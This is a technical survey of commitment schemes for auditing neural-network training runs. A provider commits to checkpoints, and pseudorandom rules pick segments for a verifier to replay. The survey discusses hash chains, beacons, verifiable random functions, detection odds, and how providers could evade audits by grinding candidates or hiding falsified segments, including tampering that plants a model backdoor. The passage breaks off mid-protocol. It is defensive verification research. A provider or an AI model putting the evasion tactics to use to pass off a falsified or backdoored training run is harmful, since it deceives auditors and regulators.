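# Commitment schemes for disclosing pseudorandomly selected training checkpoints to a verifier

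## Training checkpoints, commitments and why audits must be unpredictable

Training a neural network means adjusting a long list of numbers, the network's weights, in many small steps until the network performs its task well. The finished weights reveal almost nothing about this process, so whoever receives them cannot tell which data the trainer used, how many steps the training took, or whether the trainer followed the procedure it describes. Commitment schemes for training checkpoints use cryptography to solve part of this problem. During training, the party that trains the model (the provider) publishes short values, each of which fixes a saved copy of the model (a checkpoint) without revealing it. Later the provider discloses a few of these checkpoints to a second party (the verifier), who repeats the training between one checkpoint and the next and compares the results. A pseudorandom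 rule, a calculation whose results look random, picks the checkpoints to disclose, and the provider must not be able to predict its choices.

The people who might want such a check have different worries. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) considers a client who pays an outside service to adapt a language model. The client mostly fears that the service did less than it charged for. The service may skip some of the work, change the agreed settings or invent records, and the client sees only a model and a plausible curve of falling error. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) is written for scientists who must judge a colleague's training run before others build on it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) considers checks by governments, either as regulators of companies at home or as partners in a treaty that limits large training runs. A treaty partner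 fears that a rival state did more training than it declared, and would check for this much as nuclear inspectors check how a country uses its centrifuges.

### What a training run produces

In each step the provider feeds the network a small batch of examples, measures the error, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces it. Berghoff (2020), in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, writes one such step as a function T that takes the current network and a batch of data and returns the next network. A run of k steps is then a chain:

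f₁ = T(f₀, D₁), f₂ = T(f₁, D₂), …, fₖ = T(fₖ₋₁, Dₖ)

Here f₀ is the network before training and D₁ to Dₖ are the batches in order. If the description of T is complete, including the seeds of the random number generators, the starting network and the list of batches fully determine the result. All the checks in this field rely on this fact, which means that an honest provider and an honest verifier should get the same result from the same starting network and batches.

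But the weights alone are not enough to continue the chain. Most large models train with an optimizer such as AdamW, which keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients (the directions of adjustment) and one of the squares of those gradients. It uses both to size the next adjustment, so two runs with identical weights but different averages diverge at the next step. Xia and colleagues therefore store the trained weights, both averages, the state of the random number generator, the position in the schedule that sets the step size, the optimizer's step counters, and a cursor that marks the next item of data. Together these make up the training state, and a checkpoint is a copy of it saved at one point in training. *Training Witnesses* (2026) likewise treats the optimizer's state and the random seeds, along with the weights and the data, as inputs to each step, which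 makes the step deterministic.

Checkpoints take up a lot of storage. Berghoff put a large network of 2020 at about 134 million weights, or half a gigabyte, and estimated that each checkpoint would take at most two gigabytes, including the optimizer's averages and the hashes. At the same precision, a model with seven billion weights needs 84 gigabytes for the weights and the optimizer's two averages. Providers don't want to store that much after every step, so they save checkpoints at intervals. An epoch here is a numbered point at which the provider commits to a checkpoint (in machine learning the word usually means one pass over the data), and a segment is the training steps between two consecutive committed checkpoints.

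### Why the verifier does not simply repeat the run

Berghoff first describes a complete check, in which the verifier confirms the provider's signature, confirms that the records and data match their published hashes, and then repeats the whole training. Repeating the training takes as much computation as the final training run did, while the other steps take almost none. The verifier avoids only the experiments that the provider abandoned. This defeats the purpose of hiring a provider, and it is infeasible for a regulator who faces runs on thousands of specialized chips. Shavit adds that a company is unlikely to hand over all its data and weights, and that small differences between machines prevent a long run from repeating exactly.

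Training a second model from scratch does not help either. Nguyen and colleagues point out that two honest runs of the same procedure from different random starting weights reach different but equally valid results, so the verifier has no single correct result to compare against. But a few training steps from a fixed starting state, with a fixed sequence of batches, give the same result up to tiny rounding differences, which the verifier can allow for with a tolerance.

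If every segment follows correctly from the checkpoint before it, the whole run follows correctly from its starting point. The verifier can replay as many segments as its resources allow, gaining more assurance with each one. Replaying ten out of a thousand equal-length segments takes about one per cent of the compute used for training, and exposes far less of the provider's data than replaying the whole run.

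A replay establishes that certain data and settings turned one state into the next, but not that the data were any good. Berghoff states that a provider who openly declares poisoned training data passes the check, and that someone still has to inspect the data by other means. A commitment also cannot cover a training run that the provider never mentioned, which is why Shavit's proposal for governments relies on tracking and inspecting chips.

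### Fixing a checkpoint without showing it

A commitment works in two phases. The provider first publishes a short value, the commitment, and later opens it by disclosing the content it committed to. Anyone can then check that the content matches the commitment. A commitment should be binding, which means that the provider can open it to only one value, and hiding, which means that it reveals nothing about the content before the opening.

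The cheapest way to build one uses a cryptographic hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes. For a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint, and binding rests on that. Xia and colleagues compute the commitment for step i as

cᵢ = BLAKE3(Bᵢ ‖ ωᵢ)

where BLAKE3 is the hash function, Bᵢ is the record of the step, with fingerprints of the training state and the batch in it, the double bar means that one string follows the other, and ωᵢ is a salt of 256 random bits that the provider draws anew each time. To open the commitment, the provider hands over Bᵢ and ωᵢ, and the verifier computes the hash again.

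The salt hides the committed content. A plain hash always gives the same output for the same input, so anyone who can guess the content can test the guess by hashing it. This is a risk even for checkpoints with billions of weights, because the first checkpoint of a fine-tuning run is often a publicly available model. A record containing a step number and a learning rate may also have only a few plausible values. Equal hashes would also reveal that nothing had changed between two epochs. With 256 unknown salt bits in the input, someone who guesses the content correctly still can't confirm the guess.

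A commitment fixes the content but doesn't show that it is genuine, so the provider can commit to nonsense. Xia and colleagues note that a valid hash certifies neither the computation nor the history before the checkpoint. Only a replay tests those. Both sides must also accept the commitment's date, or the provider could claim to have sealed it earlier than it did. Berghoff has the provider sign the published value, Nguyen and colleagues enter it in a shared ledger, and Xia and colleagues have the auditor acknowledge receipt.

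A long run yields many commitments, and a Merkle tree (Berghoff says hash tree) condenses them into one value. For eight checkpoints with commitments c₁ to c₈ it looks like this:

```
                        root
               /                    \
          h1234                      h5678
         /     \                    /     \
      h12       h34              h56       h78
     /   \     /   \            /   \     /   \
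    c1   c2   c3   c4          c5   c6   c7   c8
```

Each value above the bottom row is the hash of the two values below it, and the provider publishes only the root. If the verifier asks for checkpoint 5, the provider supplies that checkpoint, its salt and the hashes c₆, h₇₈ and h₁₂₃₄, without revealing the other seven checkpoints. The verifier computes c₅ from the checkpoint and salt, hashes it with c₆ to get h₅₆, hashes that with h₇₈ to get h₅₆₇₈, and then hashes h₁₂₃₄ with h₅₆₇₈. If the result equals the published root, checkpoint 5 was in fifth place in the tree when the provider published the root.

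Doubling the number of checkpoints adds only one hash to each opening, so an opening takes ten hashes in a tree over 1,024 checkpoints and about twenty in a tree over a million. Replaying a segment requires the checkpoints at both ends. For the segment from checkpoint 4 to checkpoint 5, the provider opens both with four hashes in total (c₃, h₁₂, c₆ and h₇₈), because the verifier can compute the other hashes. Berghoff puts the training settings and a hash of every data item into the same tree, so the verifier can confirm that the batches in a replayed segment came from the declared data set.

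### The commitment has to come before the selection

Commitments don't help if the provider learns which segments the verifier will replay before it commits. *A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the general problem with a factory audit, in which a producer who can predict the sample can falsify every item outside it and still pass. Similarly, a provider that knows the selection in advance can train honestly on the selected segments and do anything it likes in the others. If it has to commit first, binding prevents it from changing the checkpoints once it learns the selection. If a bad segment is then selected, the provider can either open the checkpoints and fail the replay or refuse to open them, which a sensible verifier also treats as a failure.

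A fixed schedule breaks this rule because everyone knows the selection before the first commitment. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the verifier always replays every hundredth one. The provider can compute those ten honestly and, in the other 990, train on forbidden data or skip the training and make up the weights. The ten honest segments start from corrupted weights, but they still pass, because a replay checks only whether the end of a segment follows from its start. As Xia and colleagues observe, later steps can be correct continuations of a corrupted state. Replaying every fiftieth segment instead would double the verifier's work and make the provider compute twenty segments honestly, but it still wouldn't catch a provider who knows the schedule.

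Berghoff reaches the same conclusion and adds that the number of steps in a segment is only the provider's claim until someone replays it. Even a single predictable gap therefore matters, because a provider that knows a segment won't be replayed can report an ordinary number of steps for it and run many more, enough to include a large dose of poisoned data.

An audit also becomes somewhat predictable, in a way that is easier to overlook, if the verifier favours segments that look suspicious, such as those in which the weights moved unusually far. Berghoff argues that an attacker could spread the change over neighbouring segments until none stands out. Xia and colleagues tested an auditor that ranks steps by the changes in error and update sizes that the provider reports, then draws part of the sample from the top of the ranking and the rest from all remaining steps. In runs of 200 steps on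 a model with seven billion weights, the top group contained 9 of 15 steps with a tampered learning rate, but only 1 of 15 steps in which the provider had skipped the update. On a smaller model, audits large enough for a 90 per cent chance of sampling a tampered step took 49 and 67 per cent less time than uniform sampling in two learning-rate settings. When the skipped updates all fell outside the top group, the audit took 38 per cent longer.

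These savings are somewhat overstated, because Xia and colleagues decided how many steps to sample using their knowledge of which steps they had tampered with, which a real auditor would not have. The provider also writes the reports used for the ranking, so a careful provider can smooth them. If the provider knows the ranking rule, the auditor can rely only on the part of the sample that is spread over all the steps.

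### Where an unpredictable choice can come from

Four easily confused cryptographic tools produce values that look random. For an audit, the relevant difference is who can calculate the value and when.

A hash function's output looks random, but the function uses no secret, so anyone who has the input can immediately compute the output. The provider always has its own weights, so it can compute their hash.

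A pseudorandom generator stretches a short secret seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from truly random bits. Its only input is the seed, and it produces one string of limited length.

A pseudorandom function takes a secret key and an input and gives a random-looking output. *How to Construct Random Functions* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, 1983) introduced the idea. *Pseudorandom Functions* (Bogdanov and Rosen) defines it as a family of functions Fₛ, one for each key s. Anyone who has s and an input x can compute Fₛ(x) quickly, but no efficient procedure can distinguish Fₛ from a function chosen uniformly at random among all functions, even if it can choose each input after seeing the outputs for earlier ones. The function is like a table of coin flips too large to write down, in which the key holder can look up any entry directly. Direct lookup suits an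 audit because commitments arrive one at a time and nobody knows them in advance.

Bogdanov and Rosen stress that the definition stops making sense once the other side has the key, and they contrast this with the habit of treating a public hash function as random even to people who can read its code. If the verifier keeps the key secret and applies Fₛ to each commitment, the provider cannot foresee the result. A provider that knows the key can calculate the result for its weights before it commits, and may be tempted to alter them slightly and try again, which is called grinding.

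A public randomness beacon publishes random values that nobody should know before their release and everybody can check afterwards. Kelsey and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) specify a beacon that issues 512 fresh random bits at regular intervals, with a timestamp, a signature and a hash that links each release to the previous one. A dishonest operator could still calculate values ahead of time. To limit this, the specification mixes in unpredictable outside values and lets users combine several beacons, so that only one needs to be honest. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, documents another beacon, drand, in which several servers produce each value jointly.

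A fixed schedule for selecting checkpoints needs no extra mechanism, but it fails for the reasons above. The verifier can instead choose checkpoints after receiving the commitments. This is simple and is sound as long as the provider cannot predict the choice, but outsiders must trust that the verifier chose fairly and did not warn the provider. Deriving the selection from a beacon value published after the commitments removes most of the need for that trust. NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* project lists among its goals preventing auditors from biasing a selection and protecting them from accusations of doing so.

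In the design of Xia and colleagues, the parties register the sampling rule before training, the provider trains and commits, the auditor acknowledges the sealed record, and the first value from the public beacon drand after that moment determines the sample. Their working prototype replaces the beacon with local randomness drawn after the sealing. *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for replaying sampled intervals of training, likewise hashes the provider's commitments together with a later block hash or beacon value. The drawbacks are that the audit depends on an outside source and the provider has to keep its checkpoints until the value arrives.

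The remaining way to select checkpoints is to apply a function to the committed weights. The weights at an epoch, together with a key if the function has one, determine whether the provider must disclose that epoch's checkpoint. The selection therefore cannot be determined until the weights exist. The provider may still be able to compute it before committing, depending on who holds the key.

### What kind of provider the audit assumes

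An audit by sampling always leaves some chance that cheating goes undetected, and how much that matters depends on how strongly the provider wants to avoid being caught. Cryptographers long worked with two models of a dishonest party, the semi-honest one, which follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should, and the malicious one, which may do anything. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell added a model between these two, the covert adversary, which is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. They thought this was a fair description of many companies, politicians and diplomats, whom exposure would harm more than cheating would benefit.

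Under their definition, a protocol has deterrence factor ε if honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε. The probability is per attempt because a party that cheats in one run out of a hundred can be caught in at most one of them. Their example is similar to a checkpoint audit. One party sends two scrambled copies of a computation, and the other picks one at random to be opened and checked. The sender must fix both copies before it learns which one will be opened, so ε is one half. With ten copies, nine of which are opened, ε rises to nine tenths.

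Shavit applies this model to governments and AI developers, assuming that the provider may gain from breaking a rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. I don't read this as a claim about how all providers behave, and Aumann and Lindell do not rely on such a claim.

Their guarantee holds against every adversary, including one that does not mind being caught. Concluding from a given ε that the provider will not cheat requires a further assumption about its motives.

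That conclusion is stronger for some providers than for others. A fine-tuning service with many clients could lose its business over one failed audit, so even a modest chance of detection may keep it honest. A government that needs to complete only one forbidden training run might accept a 50% chance of being caught. Xia and colleagues plan for the harder case, a malicious provider that controls the whole computation but cannot break the hash function or predict the challenge. The audit still detects cheating by such a provider at the rate its sampling allows, but the threat of detection can't be relied on to deter it.

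## How a function of the committed weights can select the audited epochs

Hash commitments look like random numbers, so they can determine which epochs are audited. After each epoch, the provider commits to the resulting checkpoint. A keyed function turns the commitment into a number between 0 and 1, and the provider must disclose the epoch if that number is below the audit rate p.

### From a checkpoint to a decision

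At epoch t the calculation runs as follows:

```
cₜ = H(stateₜ ‖ saltₜ)      commitment to the checkpoint
hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁ ‖ cₜ)           chain value
yₜ = Fₖ(hₜ)                 trigger value, read as a number from 0 to 1

disclose epoch t if yₜ < p
```

H is a hash function, saltₜ is a fresh random salt, and Fₖ is a pseudorandom function with key k. The hash must cover the whole training state, including the optimizer's averages. In one version of *VeriML* (2019), a protocol for clients who pay a service to train a model, the service hashes only the sum of the numbers in the state. Many states have the same sum, so the hash commits the service to little more than the sum.

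The chain value hₜ fixes the whole history up to epoch t. The chain starts from h₀, a hash of the declared settings, the data set and the starting model. Changing any checkpoint changes every later chain value, and so every later trigger value. The provider therefore can't tell which epochs it will have to disclose until it has fixed everything before them. A thousand 32-byte commitments take up only 32 kilobytes, so the verifier can keep them all and recompute the chain itself.

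The parties convert the output of Fₖ to a number between 0 and 1 by treating its bits as a whole number and dividing by the number of possible outputs. For example, a two-byte output can take 65,536 values, and with p = 1% the lowest 656 select the epoch. An output of 419 gives about 0.006, so the provider must disclose the epoch, while an output of 39,952 gives about 0.61 and requires no disclosure.

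Suppose the rule selects epoch 42. The provider hands over checkpoints 41 and 42 with their salts and the batches in between. The verifier checks both checkpoints against c₄₁ and c₄₂, replays the segment from 41 and compares the result with 42. With checkpoint 42 alone, the verifier could see the weights but not check whether training produced them. The provider only learns that it needs checkpoint 41 once checkpoint 42 exists, because y₄₂ depends on both. It must therefore keep each checkpoint until it knows whether the next epoch is selected.

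Each checkpoint has a single commitment, which serves as the end of one segment and the start of the next. Nguyen and colleagues instead have the provider commit to the start and end of each segment separately, and they acknowledge that nothing then forces the segments to join up. A provider could commit to segments from one run and deliver the model from another. Sharing commitments joins the segments, so the verifier only has to check also that the first commitment opens to the declared starting model and the last one to the delivered model.

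Schemes that commit to every stage of training and then check a few have existed for several years. In *VeriML*, the service sends identifiers for all the training iterations to the client before a random sample of the iterations is checked. Berghoff lets the verifier choose steps from a signed hash tree. In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), the provider posts a hash of the weights at each recorded stage, then supplies the weights for the stages the verifier requests. None of these three schemes uses a function of the weights to select what is checked. Shavit has firmware on the provider's chips save the weights at random moments, because a provider that knew the moment could swap in fake weights just beforehand.

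*Training Witnesses* seems to contain the earliest known published rule that computes the selection from the committed states, though an earlier one may well exist. In that paper, a sealed program hashes the record of each update and replays the update if the resulting number is low enough. The formulas above are a generic version built from standard parts and should not be credited to any single paper.

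### Who holds the key

The key could be public, or the provider or the verifier could keep it secret.

| Who keeps k secret | When the provider learns the outcome for epoch t | When it can delete checkpoint t−1, if neither t−1 nor t is selected | Who can confirm the selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | When it has computed stateₜ, before publishing anything | Immediately | Anyone |
| Provider | When it has computed stateₜ, before publishing anything | Immediately | Anyone, with a proof from the provider |
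| Verifier | When the verifier replies to hₜ | After the reply | Anyone, with a proof from the verifier |

If the key is public, Fₖ is in effect an ordinary hash function. This is the most convenient arrangement because the provider needs no contact with anyone during training, it can delete unselected checkpoints immediately, and any outsider can later confirm from the published chain that it disclosed the right epochs. But the provider can also see whether a checkpoint will be selected before committing to it, so a dishonest provider can reconsider whether to commit to that checkpoint.

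A key that only the provider holds doesn't fix this, since the provider is the party under audit and can still compute the selection in advance. The key does prevent outsiders from telling from the published chain which checkpoints the provider still has on its disks, which might matter to a company worried about theft. But it doesn't make the audit any stronger, and the verifier now needs a way to confirm that the provider evaluated the function honestly.

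If the verifier holds the key, the provider must send hₜ before it can learn whether epoch t will be audited, and by then it has already committed to that epoch's weights. The verifier can reply after every epoch without weakening the audit, because the output for one chain value doesn't help the provider predict the output for another. The verifier can also withhold all its replies until training ends, but the provider must then keep every checkpoint until that point.

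This arrangement requires some trust in the verifier. A disclosed checkpoint is a complete copy of the model, so a dishonest verifier might request the most valuable one and claim that the function selected it. It could also spare a provider it wanted to protect. The simplest safeguard is for the verifier to publish a commitment to k before training and reveal k at the end, so that everyone can recompute all the outcomes. However, the provider then discovers an improper request only after complying with it, and the verifier needs a new key for every run.

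### Proving an output without revealing the key

A verifiable random function is like a pseudorandom function, except that the secret key comes with a public one. For any input, the holder of the secret key computes the output together with a short proof, and anyone with the public key can use the proof to check that the output is correct. The proof doesn't help anyone predict the outputs for other inputs.

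One common design uses a mathematical group in which it is easy to raise an element to a power but infeasible to recover the power from the result. Everyone knows an element g, and the key holder publishes K = gᵏ. To evaluate the function on hₜ, the holder

1. hashes hₜ to an element P of the group,
2. computes Γ = Pᵏ,
3. hashes Γ to get the output yₜ, and
4. proves that the power that turns g into K also turns P into Γ, without revealing that power.

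The checker computes P from hₜ, checks the proof and hashes Γ. Only one exponent turns g into K, so each P has only one valid Γ and the holder cannot choose the output. An ordinary digital signature on hₜ may not prevent this choice, because many signature schemes allow several valid signatures on the same message, and the signer could pick the one whose hash it prefers.

The holder has to register K before training starts. Otherwise, it could choose a key after seeing the inputs and influence the selection. If the verifier holds the key, it should publish a proof for every epoch, including those it doesn't open, so that outsiders can check that it did not skip any selected epoch. No proof can show that the verifier kept k to itself. If it secretly gives k to the provider, the arrangement becomes the one with a public key, and the record would look the same.

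### The chance of catching a falsified run

Call a segment falsified if its end doesn't follow from its start by the declared training. The trigger leaves any given segment alone with probability 1 − p. If the provider can't foresee the outcomes, they are independent for practical purposes, so m falsified segments all escape with probability

(1 − p)ᵐ

and the audit selects at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. This also holds for a provider that decides as it goes along, after each reply from the verifier, whether to cheat in the next segment. Whatever has happened so far, the next falsified segment still escapes with probability 1 − p.

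With 1,000 epochs and p = 1%, the verifier replays ten segments on average, and between 4 and 16 in about 96% of runs. If the provider falsifies 100 segments, the chance that the audit misses all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the provider is caught about 63% of the time. The chance of catching the provider is about 95% with 300 falsified segments, but only 1% with one. As a rule of thumb, the audit has a 95% chance of catching a provider that falsifies about 3/p segments.

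To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of ten falsified segments, the parties need a selection probability p of about 26%, so that (1 − p)¹⁰ ≤ 0.05. The verifier would then replay around 260 of the 1,000 segments, which takes less compute than repeating the run but is still a substantial amount of work.

The formula assumes that replaying a falsified segment always exposes it. If replay exposes only a fraction q of falsified segments, because the tolerance for rounding differences is too generous, the chance of escape rises to (1 − pq)ᵐ. Improving the replay can bring q up to 1, but it can't expose segments that nobody selects. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, make this point about a related audit, in which a service splits a language model's computation of an answer into chunks and proves a few of them correct. On a model with 70 billion weights they sampled 3 of 161 chunks,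 so a single false chunk had a 1.9% chance of selection, and sampling 20 would raise this to only 12.4%. Some proof systems encode a computation so that one error spreads to many places, where a small sample will probably find it, but a plain list of committed states has no such encoding.

Tampering with a single segment can be enough to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off). Nguyen and colleagues put the chance of selecting one tampered segment at between 1.5% and 12% in their runs. The number of segments affected by a given amount of cheating also depends on how finely the parties divide the run. Suppose the provider cheats in 1% of the training steps, all in a row. With 1,000 segments, this affects ten of them, and at p = 1% the audit catches the provider 9.6% of the time. With 10,000 segments, it affects a hundred, and the chance rises to 63%. The verifier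 then replays ten times as many segments, each a tenth as long, so its replay work stays the same, but the scheme needs ten times as many commitments and disclosed checkpoints.

The number of false segments also depends on how the provider falsifies a checkpoint. If it alters a checkpoint and trains honestly from the altered version, only the segment leading up to that checkpoint is false. If it records a fake checkpoint but continues the real training from the genuine one, the segments on both sides of the fake are false. Lim and Yong describe the same effect in their chunks. A verifier that wants a guarantee should assume that each falsified checkpoint makes only one segment false.

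### Drawing a fixed number of epochs

The verifier could instead wait until the run is over and draw exactly s of the N epochs at random, never the same one twice. The chance that the draw includes at least one of m falsified segments is then

1 − C(N − m, s) / C(N, s)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Xia and colleagues give this formula alongside the one for independent selection, and *OVIG* also draws its sample without replacement. For a run of 1,000 epochs the two methods compare as follows.

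| Falsified segments | Independent selection, p = 1% | Ten epochs without replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 65.3% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 97.2% |

Drawing a fixed number of epochs catches falsified segments slightly more often than selecting each epoch independently, because it never produces an unusually small sample. It also makes the verifier's workload predictable. The difference stays small at higher sampling rates. For example, catching ten falsified segments with 95% probability takes a fixed draw of 258 epochs, compared with an average of 259 under independent selection.

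The fixed draw is weak when the provider learns the selection during training. Nguyen and colleagues found this weakness in their own protocol, which fixes the total number of draws but reveals them one pass over the data at a time. Once all the draws have appeared, the provider knows that nobody will check the rest of the run. Nguyen and colleagues propose selecting each segment independently instead, with the same average number of checks, so that the provider learns nothing about later draws from earlier ones. A trigger computed from each commitment automatically selects segments independently.

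Disclosing the ten epochs with the lowest trigger values would fix the number of disclosures. If the provider sees the values as it trains, this scheme has the same weakness, because a few very low values early in the run make it unlikely that any later epoch will be among the lowest ten, and the provider can tell when this has happened. Hiding the values until the end of the run solves the problem, but the provider then has to keep all its checkpoints.

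### When the provider can try several states

All the detection figures so far assume that the provider gets one outcome per epoch. With a public trigger, or one whose key the provider holds, it can compute the outcome for a candidate state, discard that state and try another. Suppose it can evaluate the trigger on A candidate states at each epoch. The audit catches a falsified epoch only if the trigger selects all A candidates, which happens with probability pᴬ. So the chance that m falsified segments all escape can be as high as

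(1 − pᴬ)ᵐ

When A = 1, this reduces to the earlier formula. If p = 1% and the provider falsifies 100 segments, the chance of catching the provider is 63% for A = 1. One spare candidate per epoch (A = 2) lowers that chance to about 1%, and a second (A = 3) lowers it to about 0.01%.

Raising the audit rate helps little if the provider can choose among several candidates. At p = 26%, the chance of catching at least one of ten falsified segments is 95% with one candidate per segment (A = 1), 50% with two, and about 1% with five. To have a 1% chance of catching a single falsified epoch when the provider has 100 candidates for it, the trigger would have to select more than 95% of all epochs.

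Cheating is easiest when audits are rare. At p = 1%, 99 out of 100 states escape selection, so a cheat's first candidate will usually work. The computation needed for training offers no protection, since a falsified state doesn't have to come from training. Lim and Yong timed a comparable search in their own system, where the selection originally depended only on commitments that the service itself had made. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

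The Fiat-Shamir method derives challenges from a public hash in much the same way, and cryptographers widely consider it safe. In an interactive proof, the prover sends a message, the verifier replies with a random challenge, and the prover has to answer it. Fiat and Shamir replaced the verifier's challenge with a hash of everything the prover has sent so far, so that the prover can produce the whole proof alone. The prover can search for a favorable challenge there too, but the search succeeds less often than it does when the committed weights select the audited epochs.

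Designers of such proofs make sure that a prover with a false claim can answer only a small fraction of the possible challenges, for example one in 2¹²⁸. If the prover makes A attempts, its chance of getting a challenge it can answer is at most about A/2¹²⁸. With 2⁸⁰ attempts, that is still only about one in 280 trillion. In a checkpoint audit at p = 1%, however, a prover with a false claim can answer 99 out of 100 possible challenges.

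Deriving the whole selection from the final chain value is safer than using a separate trigger at every epoch, but far from Fiat-Shamir's level of security. The provider needs one selection that misses all its falsified segments, and its chance of finding one in A attempts is at most A(1 − p)ᵐ. With 300 falsified segments and p = 1%, it would need about 20 attempts on average. If a tenth of the segments are false, about 840 independent draws reduce the chance of escape to one in 2¹²⁸. That means replaying much of a run of 1,000 segments, but less than 0.1% of a run of a million. Dividing the run very finely could therefore in principle make a public selection safe against large-scale cheating, but not against a provider that falsifies only a handful of segments.

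If the hash in the Fiat-Shamir method omits something, a dishonest prover can choose it after seeing the challenge. *VRMaaS* (2026), a system for proving that a service computed its scores of language model outputs correctly, hashes the full public statement and all earlier messages before it derives any challenge. The statement includes the identifiers of the request, model, verifier and configuration. Similarly, the h₀ of a checkpoint trigger should cover the settings, the data set, the starting model, the audit rate and an identifier for the run. Otherwise the provider could see which epochs it has to disclose and only then choose, for instance, which data set to declare.

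### Limiting the provider to one attempt

Each remedy is meant to bring A back to 1. If the verifier holds the key, the provider can't evaluate the trigger, however many candidate states it prepares. The provider also can't evaluate a trigger that depends on a public value that doesn't exist yet, so the parties can compute yₜ from hₜ and the first beacon value released after the provider commits. Xia and colleagues derive their whole sample this way after training, from the final chain value and a later beacon value. *OVIG* also selects segments with randomness that appears only after the commitment, as do Nguyen and colleagues.

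Neither remedy works unless the provider is tied to one commitment per epoch. Lim and Yong point out that a service could register many candidate commitments before a beacon value appears and then submit the one that fared best, or gain the same advantage by choosing which past beacon value to use. They therefore require a separate, trusted service to record exactly one commitment per request before any challenge exists, and the parties to fix the beacon round in advance.

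In training, the equivalent is a timestamped receipt, which the verifier or an independent registry issues by signing each hₜ with its epoch number and the time. The issuer refuses to sign a second one for the same epoch. The timestamp must be on the commitment, because the date of a beacon value doesn't show when the provider became bound. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* lists, among the rules that rival governments might agree on, a requirement that developers commit all checkpoints, without revealing them, to at least one independent governing body. Such a body could issue the receipts.

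Receipts are less effective with a public trigger because the provider can still test candidates before submitting one, and regular deadlines only limit how many it has time to test. If the provider can also choose the salt freely, it can change the outcome without changing the weights, so it should commit to the complete list of salts before training begins.

Another option is to allow only one evaluation per state. A sealed program or device holds the key, evaluates the trigger once for each commitment and then replaces the key, so that nobody can evaluate the trigger again for the same epoch. *Training Witnesses* uses this approach. The protection depends on the seal, since a provider that extracts the key can evaluate the trigger as often as it likes.

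If the provider can abandon a run without penalty when the trigger selects a falsified segment, it can regain the extra attempts by restarting under a new run identifier. With 300 falsified segments and p = 1%, each run has a 4.9% chance that none of them is selected, so the provider has an even chance of getting at least one run through in 14 attempts. An abandoned run must therefore count as a failed audit, as a refusal to disclose does.

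But honest training runs also crash, and engineers sometimes return to an earlier checkpoint when training becomes unstable, so the rule needs to allow for this. The provider could record the return in the same chain, as a new entry that identifies the earlier checkpoint. The abandoned epochs would stay in the record and remain subject to disclosure. The provider would then get a new selection outcome only for new training, and going back would not undo the selection of any earlier segment.

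### What the provider has to store

For large models, one of the main advantages of deciding each epoch as it happens is that unselected checkpoints can be deleted. In a common training setup, a checkpoint stores about 14 bytes per parameter: two for the copy used in the calculations, four for a more precise copy, and four for each of the optimizer's two averages. For a model with 70 billion parameters, one checkpoint therefore takes up about 980 gigabytes, and all 1,000 checkpoints take up about 1 petabyte.

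If the provider learns each outcome promptly and p is 1%, it keeps ten pairs of checkpoints on average, or about 20 terabytes. It also needs space for the latest checkpoint and its predecessor, plus one more checkpoint for each epoch that passes while it waits for a reply. The total is about a fiftieth of the full petabyte. Nguyen and colleagues, whose protocol also deletes unselected segments, measured storage savings of 5 to 17 times on networks with at most 500,000 parameters.

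The saving shrinks as the audit rate rises. At p = 26%, the provider has to keep about 450 of the 1,000 checkpoints, or roughly 440 terabytes. Each of the roughly 260 selected segments needs two checkpoints, but the total is below 520 because neighbouring selected segments share one. The saving disappears if the selection comes only after training. In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, for example, the provider must be able to produce any recorded stage when the verifier asks, so its storage grows with the number of stages times the size of the model.

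A provider that deletes checkpoints still has to hash every one in full first, so it hashes about a petabyte over the run. In Lim and Yong's system, the verifier can later ask for proofs of further chunks under the same commitments. But a provider that has deleted 980 checkpoints can no longer open them. If suspicion arises a year later, it can only try to recreate them by training again from one it kept, and because the commitments are hashes, each recreated checkpoint has to match the original in every bit.

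## Proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data: checking segments after the checkpoints are handed over

Early checkpoint audits also required every bit to match. *VeriML* combined commitments with random checks in 2019. In 2020, Berghoff, at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, proposed a signed hash tree from which the verifier later chooses segments to check. For each checkpoint, the tree holds the weights, the number of steps so far, and the indices of the data items used to reach the next checkpoint.

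Replaying a segment must reproduce the next checkpoint exactly. In Berghoff's example, a verifier who checks 50 of 2,500 segments misses all five falsified ones about 90% of the time. Five ordinary segments might hold too little poisoned data to do much harm, unless the provider hides extra steps in them.

Berghoff treats training as fully deterministic, so the scheme makes no allowance for rounding. Training on real hardware is rarely that consistent. *OVIG* notes that an honest provider and an honest verifier can get slightly different results because their devices add numbers in a different order. The next proposal therefore compared weights by distance.

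### Logging a run and replaying its largest steps

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) addresses a different dispute, in which someone steals a finished model and claims to have trained it. The real owner can produce a record of the training, but the thief has only the final weights and would have to forge one. The same kind of record can help a company that spreads its training over computers it doesn't trust. Jia and colleagues wanted forging a record to take at least as much computation as training the model. They don't count a forgery as successful if the thief uses that much computation, because the thief then gains nothing from the theft.

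Their protocol has five steps.

1. The provider trains as usual and saves the weights every k steps. For every step, it also records which data items were in the batch, a hash of those items, and settings such as the learning rate.
2. It encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and has the signature timestamped or enters it in a public ledger.
3. The verifier decrypts the record and checks the starting weights. A statistical test shows whether the numbers in each layer plausibly come from the random distribution that the provider names. If the provider started from an existing model, that model needs a training record of its own.
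4. The verifier measures how far the weights moved in each segment and ranks the segments within each pass over the data by this distance.
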